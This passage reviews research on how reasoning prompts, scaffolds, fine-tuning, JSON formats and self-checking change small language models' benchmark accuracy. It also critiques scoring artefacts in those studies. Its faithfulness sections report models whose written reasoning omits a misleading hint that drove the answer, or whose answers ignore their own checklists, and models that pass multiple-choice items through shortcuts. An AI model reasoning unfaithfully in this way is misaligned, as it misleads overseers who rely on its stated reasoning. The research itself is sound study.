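Training might teach a small model to carry out a scaffold it has trouble with. Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025) tested this in *Humains-Junior* by fine-tuning Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. All three work for Inpris, the company that built the fine-tuned model, also called Humains-Junior, so they have an interest in the result.

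The test was FACTS Grounding, which measures whether a model answers questions using only a supplied document. This task is quite different from solving mathematics problems. Three larger models judged the replies.

The scaffold, which included one worked example, told the model to compare its prior knowledge with the information in the document, write a short analysis and then answer. In one case, a user asked for the best bedside crib, and the document reviewed ten of them. Without the scaffold, Humains-Junior named one product as the best, but with it the model responded that the review had no single winner and described how to choose.

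The company fine-tuned on 300 million tokens from customer conversations in which larger models had used the scaffold. The conversations included technical support and sales, but nothing from the benchmark. The table shows accuracy on the same 500 questions.

| | No scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.0% | 58.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 55.0% | 72.7% |

The scaffold alone added 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Fine-tuning alone added nothing, but the two together added 17.7 points. Yaron and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model to carry out the checking procedure without giving it new facts. The results fit that explanation. NVIDIA's reasoning switch similarly relies on training to make a system prompt work.

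The result does not rule out a useful gain from the scaffold alone, since a p-value of 0.08 corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 7.4 points. Counting how often the untrained model wrote the requested analysis would help show whether it failed to follow the scaffold or followed it without benefit.

Yaron and colleagues also report that the scaffold, without any fine-tuning, raised GPT-4o's score on the first 100 questions by 11.8 points from a baseline of 73.5%. Elsewhere they give the baseline on those questions as 78%, which would reduce the gain to 7.3 points.

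## When reasoning instructions make answers worse

Training can also turn a helpful instruction into a harmful one. *Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of putting the comment "# Think step by step before implementing" above programming problems. On HumanEval, the comment raised the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small base model for programming, by 13.4 points but lowered the score of the instruction-tuned version by 15.2 points.

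### One comment, opposite effects

Ghoshal and colleagues used greedy decoding and allowed 512 tokens per reply. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved, with changes calculated before rounding.

| | No comment | "Think step by step" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, base | 9.8 | 23.2 | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, base | 17.7 | 34.1 | +16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, base | 15.9 | 44.5 | +28.7 |
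| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, tuned | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, tuned | 84.1 | 83.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, tuned | 84.1 | 86.6 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, base | 9.1 | 6.7 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, tuned | 67.7 | 65.9 | −1.8 |

The changes for the two larger tuned models and for DeepSeek were not significant. The 1.5B Qwen models showed the same pattern on two other programming benchmarks, but the effects were much smaller. The base version gained 4.0 and 3.4 points, and the tuned version lost 3.6 and 2.6, though the 2.6-point loss could be chance. Models with 7 billion parameters can also score lower, since the general-purpose Qwen-2.5-7B in Kurtulush's tests lost 28.7 points on HumanEval.

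Ghoshal and colleagues attribute the reversal to instruction tuning. But the tuned models received their prompts in a chat template, while the base models received plain text, so the difference in format could also explain the reversal.

The base model's gain may also have little to do with reasoning. The researchers tried ten other comments on half of the HumanEval problems. The base model solved 4.9% of these 82 problems with no comment, 15.9% with "Think step by step" and 22.0% with "Use type hints throughout". All eleven comments raised its score. Perhaps almost any comment makes a base model more likely to continue with a finished program.

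The drop in the tuned model's score depended more on the instruction's wording. On the same 82 problems, its score fell from 47.6% to 34.1% with "Think step by step" and to 43.9% with an instruction to break the problem into sub-problems, but rose to 48.8% with "Plan your solution before coding".

### Replies that ran out of room

"Think step by step" lengthened the tuned 1.5B model's average reply from 227 to 339 tokens. The number of problems on which the reply reached the token limit without a complete block of code rose from 2 (1.2%) to 15 (9.1%). None of those replies passed the tests.

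Complete replies without the comment were correct 66.7% of the time. If the model would have solved the additional cut-off problems at that rate, truncation cost it

7.9 × 0.667 ≈ 5.3 points

That is about a third of the total loss. The true share may be smaller, because long replies probably come from harder problems.

Accuracy also fell among complete replies, from 66.7% to 52.3%. Because 90.9% of replies were complete, this 14.4-point drop accounts for about 13 points overall. Adding the loss from incomplete replies gives about 18 points instead of 15.2, which suggests that the token counts come from a slightly different run. Even so, a higher token limit alone would probably not have prevented most of the loss.

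DeepSeek's tuned model wrote only 2 more tokens on average with the comment, which fits its nearly unchanged score. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's training focused on plain code, while Qwen's included more explanation. They can't check this without the companies' training data.

They also suggest that writing an explanation interferes with writing the code. A model trained to go straight from a problem to a program may do worse when it has to write an explanation first. This remains a conjecture, because the drop among complete replies shows that something besides truncation did harm but doesn't identify the cause. A useful test would be to have the model write its program after irrelevant text as long as its explanation.

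### Probes and a prompt for each problem

Ghoshal and colleagues trained linear probes to detect from a hidden state whether the prompt contained the "Think step by step" comment. In all four small models, the probes' accuracy passed 90% within the first four layers. They conclude that the same internal signal can lead to opposite results, depending on a model's training.

The probes support a narrower conclusion because the instruction was always the same line. As in Usama and Chang's study, a probe could succeed by recognising the wording, whether or not the model treated it as an instruction to reason. It would be more informative to test whether probes can distinguish several differently worded reasoning instructions from other comments.

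The study also includes a system that chooses among 12 prompt styles: the 11 comments and no comment. The system runs the model once on the problem without a comment and takes the last token's hidden state from an early layer, the third in the small models. A small network uses this state to estimate how likely each style is to produce a working program, and the system picks the style with the highest estimate. Choosing a style takes 84 milliseconds, compared with about 2.6 seconds to write the program.

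To train the network, they ran every style on half of the problems and recorded which programs passed. Each model needs its own network.

With the tuned Qwen model, the system solved 53.7% of the other 82 HumanEval problems, compared with 47.6% for no comment and 34.1% for "Think step by step". This was the only one of eight combinations of model and benchmark in which the system did significantly better than "Think step by step".

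The system scored below the best single style in all eight cases. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the system, because the researchers picked the best style using the test results. In seven cases the difference wasn't significant, but tests with only 82 problems can easily miss a real difference. Anyone who has collected the training data can also use it to choose a single good comment to use on every problem, which is simpler.

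### Mistakes that carry forward

Researchers usually study how a mistake in a chain-of-thought affects later reasoning by inserting an error and letting the model continue. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that an inserted arithmetic error reduced accuracy by 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, 56% for Gemma 3 4B and 58% for Ministral 3B. The average drop across all the models tested, including larger ones, was 18%.

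Findings differ on whether early or late errors in reasoning lower accuracy more. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a wrong first step substantially lowered the accuracy of reasoning models. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number in the last of four steps lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 51.7%, compared with 14.6% for a wrong number in the second step.

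Late errors may do so much damage partly because the last step often states the answer and the model copies it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes tests in which 3B and 8B models received completed chains. When the steps were correct but the answer line was wrong, the models gave the correct answer 40% and 35% of the time. When the steps were corrupted but the answer line was correct, they gave it 95% and 99% of the time.

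Among the 21,238 continuations in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), 27.8% carried an inserted error forward, 26.9% corrected it and 45.3% bypassed it without comment. Models carried errors forward more often on questions that were harder for them. Across MMLU subjects, the share carried forward ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

These experiments show that errors can spread, but not that this spread explains why a reasoning instruction lowers overall accuracy. An instruction lowers overall accuracy only if it spoils more answers than it corrects. Small models make such errors on GSM8K too, yet writing out steps greatly improves their accuracy there.

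### Medical questions and clinical records

In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave MedGemma-4B, Google's small medical model, 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. A chain-of-thought prompt turned 750 correct answers wrong and 512 wrong answers correct, so accuracy fell from 47.6% to 41.9%.

In one case, the model recognised organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote. It then kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. This case fits Sadanandan and Behzadan's argument that longer reasoning gives errors more chances to compound.

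Other causes could have contributed to the overall loss. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, and the scoring software counted any reply it couldn't parse as wrong. A minimal prompt that asked for only the answer scored 43.0%, almost as low as chain-of-thought, so a change of wording can lower accuracy by several points without adding any reasoning. When the researchers skipped the written reply and took the option letter the model rated most probable, accuracy rose to 51.8%.

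Written reasoning seems to help models little with clinical records, which are full of abbreviations and fragments. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models in nine languages on 87 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or extracting events from a patient's notes. When asked to reason step by step, 82 of the models had lower average scores.

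The small Llama models' scores hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.4 points, Llama 3.2 3B lost 1.3 and Llama 3.2 1B lost 0.9. Some other small models lost much more, including Gemma 2 9B, which lost 5.1 points, and BioMistral-7B, a medical model, which lost 9.6.

Wu and colleagues conclude that weaker models' scores fall more. This holds for the average losses of five groups of models, measured as percentages of the original scores. It doesn't hold within the Llama 3.1 family, where the 70B model lost 4.0 points and the 8B model lost none.

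They also found that the loss grew with the length of the reasoning, even though they compared both prompts on the same questions. This pattern is consistent with accumulating errors, but written steps may also be less useful on questions that lead to long reasoning. They checked for the pattern only in GPT-4o and three models with at least 70 billion parameters.

### When the scorer reads the wrong answer

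Some reported losses may come from the scoring software. In *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, Vaddi (2026) tested seven open-weight models and two commercial ones on legal questions. The chain-of-thought prompt listed four steps, from identifying the legal concepts to giving the answer.

On CaseHOLD, where the model chooses which of five legal holdings fits a court opinion, the prompt lowered accuracy by 8.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 21.0 for Llama 3.2 3B and 37.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. Vaddi suggests that the models stopped following the multiple-choice format while reasoning.

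But when a reply contained several valid labels, the scoring software counted the first as the answer, much like the faulty script that Kurtulush had to correct. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.7% with chain-of-thought, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, which is consistent with such an error. Rescoring the saved replies by their final answers would show how much of the drop in accuracy is real.

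In ContractNLI, a model must decide whether a contract clause supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The same prompt raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on this task by 14.0 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 9.0. Without the prompt, the 3B model averaged 27.3%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may come from clearer answers.

### Reasoning inside a strict format

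A system prompt may ask for reasoning and also require JSON so that other software can read the reply. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by blocking every token that would break its rules. The table shows the small models' percent accuracy on MATH-500 with their thinking modes off.

| | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
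|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 74.9 | 68.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 90.5 | 84.2 | 80.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4 | 55.5 | 44.6 |

A language model judged whether the answers were mathematically equivalent to the correct ones, so unusual notation is unlikely to explain the drops in accuracy. The JSON format included a field for reasoning, but formatted replies were still usually shorter than free-form ones. Correct answers most often became wrong when the format lengthened or shortened the reply the most. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the format disrupts the model's reasoning.

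Lee and colleagues found that, across six open-weight models and several formats, requesting a format caused most of the loss, an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it added 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports almost the opposite. In its tests of three models, requesting JSON lowered scores by at most 3.4 points and sometimes raised them, while enforcing it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25.3 points and Qwen3-8B's by only 1.2. Because these results conflict, it makes sense to test the request and the enforcement separately on the model in question.

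Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by using two calls. The model answered freely in the first call and converted that answer to the required format in the second. On MATH-500, averaged over four formats, this cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy loss from 8 points to 1 and SmolLM3-3B's from 10 to 0. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens.

The prompt still has to request a format when software will read the result. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.9% of GSM8K problems without format instructions, but none of its replies was valid JSON.

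In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested whether truncation explains such losses in commercial models. A detailed JSON prompt lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on the hardest MATH problems by 36.2 points, largely because replies hit the token limit. GPT-4o-mini lost 28.0 points, and the loss remained when Fan raised the limit enough to eliminate truncation.

Fan also asked for the same content in ordinary prose, including a restatement of the problem, the known values and a check of each step. This lowered accuracy by 8.0 points for Haiku and 8.6 for GPT-4o-mini compared with a short "think step by step" prompt. Detailed reasoning instructions can therefore reduce accuracy even without a strict format, at least in these two models.

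### Thirteen scores of zero

Scoring problems may also explain a result in mathematics. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vats, Min and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a commercial model, on 56 kinds of school mathematics problem, with 500 of each. They tested no small models.

The answer-only prompt required just the final answer and listed seven formatting rules. The chain-of-thought prompt required step-by-step work and had similar rules for the final line. Overall accuracy was 28.8% with the answer-only prompt and 39.0% with the chain-of-thought prompt. But on 13 kinds of problem, accuracy was 0% with the chain-of-thought prompt and above 0% on every one with the answer-only prompt.

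The scoring software may have failed to read the answers to the 13 kinds of question, all of which require something other than a single number, such as a list, an algebraic expression or "True" or "False". Vats and colleagues instead suggest that explicit reasoning interferes with direct judgments and with tasks such as sorting. Their explanation is hard to believe for questions about whether a number is prime, because random guessing should get many of those right.

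A smaller experiment in the same study supports this explanation. On one of the 13 kinds, which involves sorting, GPT-4o scored 76% when the prompt encouraged full reasoning and 28% when it allowed none. The zeros are therefore poor evidence that reasoning itself makes answers worse.

The elaborate answer-only prompt did very badly on some tasks. When models converted numbers between bases, accuracy was 78% with a simple prompt and 8.6% with the elaborate one. Vats and colleagues blame the number of formatting rules, but the elaborate prompt also forbade any working. In their separate test of reasoning, accuracy on the same task rose from 8% with no working to 62% with full working, so the ban could account for most of the difference.

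### Rules that stop helping

A prompt that helps one model may hurt its successor. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) tested a prompt that told OpenAI's models to reason step by step, use only the information in the problem and avoid common sense. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4o scored 97% with these rules and 93% with ordinary chain-of-thought. On 1,317 problems, the newer GPT-5 scored 94.0% with the rules and 96.4% without them.

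In one problem, a phone is "two times older" than another that is one year old. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 interpreted this as twice as old, which was the intended meaning, but with the rules it added two years to one and got three. Khan argues that the rules prevent careless assumptions in weaker models but make stronger ones too literal.

The GPT-4o advantage is only four problems. The study covers one benchmark and only commercial models, so it gives little guidance for an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

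## Whether the reasoning improves or only the answer

Nearly all the scores so far count only final answers, but steps and answers can fail to match in three ways.

A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, gives the example of a model asked for 15% of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, which should give 16, but it miscalculates the product and writes 12, the correct answer.

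A model can also reason correctly and then give a wrong answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) examined 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by the smaller commercial models. In 42 of these, the model derived the correct result step by step and then wrote a different one as its final answer.

Finally, the steps may have no effect on the answer. This is clearest when the reply begins with the answer. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) presents a prompt that instructs the model to answer immediately and then justify its answer as a way to improve performance. The justification can't affect an answer that comes before it, so any gain has to come from the instruction itself.

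### Grading the steps

Advani had three commercial models grade every step of 10,734 replies from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B to questions from GSM8K, ARC and HotpotQA. A correct step got 1, a partly flawed one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Each step took the majority grade, and a reply's score was the average over its steps. Replies that scored below 0.8 were classed as flawed. By this measure, 50% of Mistral's correct answers, 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's came with flawed reasoning.

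These rates depend heavily on the cut-off. One wrong step makes a four-step solution count as flawed, because it scores 0.75, but not a five-step solution, which scores 0.8. The judges also found flaws behind more of Llama's correct answers on GSM8K (59%) than on ARC (47%), which is odd because wrong reasoning can easily lead to the right option in ARC's multiple-choice questions but seldom produces the right number in GSM8K. Many of the flaws may therefore have been minor or wrongly identified by the judges.

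Advani reports an agreement of 0.657 on 500 steps, measured by

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judges' agreement was thus about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect. But models that agree with each other can still miss the same errors. When *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge of difficult mathematics, it labelled the great majority of steps as correct.

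Small models are even weaker judges. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), small open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the leading commercial models did. One strict prompt brought the rate of accepting flawed proofs close to zero, but a judge can also do that by rejecting nearly every proof. On a test set with 140 flawed and 60 sound proofs, rejecting every proof would give 70% accuracy.

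### Testing whether the steps determine the answer

Grading the steps can't show whether they produced the answer, because the model may write a sound argument that it didn't use. Researchers call a chain-of-thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and they test for faithfulness in three main ways.

One test is to cut the reasoning steps short and make the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the missing steps weren't necessary. Another is to insert an error into a step and see whether the answer changes. The third is to plant a misleading hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". Researchers select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

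These tests go back to two 2023 studies, described in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the misleading hints and concluded that written reasoning is systematically unfaithful. Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself, for example by adding mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed.

An unchanged answer after an error is inserted into a model's reasoning is ambiguous, because the model may have noticed and repaired the error. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found such repairs in all the models it tested, though the models it names have at least 32 billion parameters. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that a model that is confident in its first answer may do better to return to that answer than to follow faulty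 steps.

The steps clearly matter in mathematics, since the reasoning models that He and colleagues tested lost most of their accuracy on MATH-500 without them. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each model's answers before and after the steps on questions where chain-of-thought often helps little, such as those testing common sense or analytical reasoning. Instruction-tuned models, including Llama 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, changed their answer in 25% of cases on average. Models that learned to reason from a stronger model's replies, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, changed theirs in 65%.

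The researchers also tracked the probability of the final answer after every step. In the instruction-tuned models, this probability usually changed little except on hard questions. This suggests that the steps mostly justified an answer the model was already likely to give.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran the hint test on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, or black squares beside one option. With every model, dataset and type of hint, at least 80% of the replies that switched to the hinted answer never mentioned the hint. Another model judged whether each reply mentioned the hint, and it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, so the exact share is uncertain.

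Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a reply may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning in these replies with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with the black squares. The reasoning had influenced those answers even though it didn't mention the hint. Lewis-Lim and colleagues similarly found that in two small distilled models, reasoning that never mentioned the hint still moved the model toward the hinted answer.

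Sampling more replies also brought out more mentions. With the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 replies from Gemma mentioned it was close to 90%. This is little comfort to someone who reads a single reply. If each reply mentioned the hint only 13% of the time, independently, the chance for 16 replies would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

For the metadata and the black squares, extra replies hardly helped.

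Reasoning models seem to mention hints more often, though the questions differ between studies. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model.

### Editing a checklist

A scaffold that requires a checklist makes it easier to test whether the answer depends on the checklist, because the answer should follow from it by a fixed rule. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had models grade chemistry answers by marking six to eight rubric items true or false and then giving a score. They then edited the rubric and asked for the score again.

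Llama 3.1 8B's score matched its own rubric in only 35% of cases, and it matched both the original and the edited rubric in 27%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 28% and 5%. A prompt that described the structured reasoning as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" didn't reliably help. It lowered the 8B model's rate of matching both rubrics from 27% to 17%, but raised the equivalent rate on a fact-checking task from 26% to 35%.

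Much of the problem was arithmetic. When models passed the checklist to software that calculated the result, the drop in consistency caused by editing fell below 3 points in most tests. A model can therefore fill in a checklist correctly and still fail to work out the answer it implies.

On another task, models had to check a statement against a table. Asking them to write a database query before answering raised average accuracy from 41% to 49%. However, their answers matched both the original and the edited query in only about 22% of cases. The prompt therefore improved accuracy without making the answers depend reliably on the query.

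### How the tests compare with expert labels

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two commercial models. The experts couldn't see how a model had reached its answer, so they judged from signs in the text, such as skipped steps or an explanation that ignored some of the options. Their agreement was high (κ between 0.81 and 0.97), but Shen and colleagues calculated it after the experts had discussed their disagreements, and discarded the cases that remained unresolved.

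The reasoning was unfaithful in 23% of the 790 correct answers and 52% of the 393 wrong ones. Accuracy and faithfulness tend to go together in these labels, but not always. On algebra problems, Qwen was more accurate than Llama (88.6% to 75.3%), yet its reasoning was unfaithful slightly more often (26% to 22%). *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) found only weak or inconsistent links between correctness and a measure based on the model's own predictions.

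The table shows how well several methods identified the chains from Llama 3.1 8B that the experts had labeled unfaithful. The F1 score combines the share of flagged chains that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the method flagged. A perfect score is 100.

| | Logic | Common misconceptions | Algebra | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.4 | 42.7 | 37.4 | 43.8 |
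| Cutting the steps short | 48.6 | 52.6 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Inserting an error | 47.9 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 51.6 |
| Judging model | 77.7 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 |

The judging model matches the experts most closely, perhaps because both rely on the same signs in the text. That doesn't make it the best measure of what happened inside Llama. Inserting an error matches the experts nearly as well on algebra, where each step usually depends on the one before.

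### Right choices without the question

A reasoning prompt can also raise accuracy by making a model better at taking tests. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions and compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on three benchmarks. Reasoning raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-5 chose correctly on 55.7% of the ARC items, where guessing would get about a quarter right.

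In one item, the missing question asked what could best demonstrate a reaction that releases heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, which was the correct answer, but its reason was that the engine was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

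Most of the strategies were less superficial than this. Models often recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or tried to reconstruct the missing question. On ARC, the reconstructed question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered wrongly. None of the 12 models is a small open-weight model, so the size of this effect in Llama 3.1 8B is unknown.

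The answer format can also hide bad reasoning when the model is given the question. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025), about 96% of Gemma's faulty replies on one set of true-or-false questions had the right verdict but wrong reasoning.

### What checking requires

To follow instructions such as "check your work" or "look for contradictions", a model has to detect its mistakes, correct them and leave correct work unchanged. It has to do this with the same weights that produced the mistakes, and the mistaken text is now part of its input.

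Checking for contradictions also requires a search. Ten statements form 45 pairs, and some conflicts appear only when several statements are combined. Llama 3.1 8B failed to report conflicts of this kind in Islam and colleagues' test.

Detecting an error doesn't guarantee that a model will fix it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), software flagged suspicious steps and told the model about them. The model fixed at most 11.8% of the real errors, though it left nearly all the correct steps unchanged. Models can also correct errors without detecting them. A Claude model in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) detected 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%, presumably because it solved some problems again without identifying what had gone wrong.

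Let a be the model's accuracy before the check, r the share of wrong answers it repairs and d the share of right answers it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ad

A model that starts at 80% accuracy has four right answers for every wrong one. If it changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, it has to correct 20% of its wrong answers to stay at 80%.

### Repairs and damage in small models

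In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback tended to get worse. In an extreme case from *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo was asked to reconsider its answers on a logic task and corrected 98% of the wrong ones but also changed 83% of the right ones.

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters with thinking turned off. After each answer, they prompted the model to review its reasoning, fix any errors and otherwise keep the answer. The table shows the results for the two smallest models, with 300 questions per test. It counts an answer as changed only if the model gave a readable answer both before and after the review.

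| | Answers changed (%) | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, GSM8K | 4.5 | +1.0 |
| 0.8B, MMLU | 19.9 | −2.3 |
| 0.8B, ARC | 17.2 | −4.7 |
| 2B, GSM8K | 15.5 | −2.3 |
| 2B, MMLU | 7.4 | −2.3 |
| 2B, ARC | 7.5 | −5.3 |

Reviewing did more harm than good in five of the six tests, although 2.3 points is only seven questions. In the median test, these two models changed 5.5% of their readable answers from right to wrong. For the 4B and 9B models on the same benchmarks, the figure was 0.1%, mainly because they rarely changed their answers.

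The larger models nevertheless appeared to benefit. Qwen3.5 9B gained 14.5 points on MMLU, but only 0.8 of those came from changing one readable answer to another. About a fifth of its first replies had no answer the scoring software could read, and the review gave the model a second chance to supply one. When Chen and colleagues made the model choose an option letter straight after its existing reasoning, both before and after the review, the gain fell to 5.3 points. Some of the improvement may therefore be real.

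The same problem can make a review look harmful. The review lowered the 2B model's GSM8K score by 21.3 points with an earlier prompt that often led to cut-off replies, but by 1.7 points with clearer prompts and more room to reply.

Advani tested a checking instruction in the system prompt, "Verify each step before proceeding", and separately asked models to critique their finished reasoning. Both usually lowered the step scores, though the average drop was small, about 0.15 standard deviations. Calculation errors became a smaller share of all errors, while fabricated facts and logical leaps became larger shares. Advani argues from this that the models produce text that resembles reflection and invent new errors along the way. But shares add up to 100%, so a drop in calculation errors would raise the other shares even if the number of other errors stayed the same.

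*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) reports that a local model improved by revising its own answers on GSM8K, where it started at 75%, but not on HumanEval, where it started at 96.3%. This fits the formula, since a less accurate model has more wrong answers to repair, though some of the gain could come from fixing answer formats.

Checking works best when the task provides a clear test of the answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five larger models logic problems that required setting each variable to true or false so that a list of conditions held. A model can check such an answer one condition at a time. After reviewing their answers, the models corrected a wrong answer on 3% to 32.5% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1%. On harder multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected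 a wrong answer on 12.75% of the questions but changed a right answer to a wrong one on 13.25%, losing more than a third of its right answers.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so.
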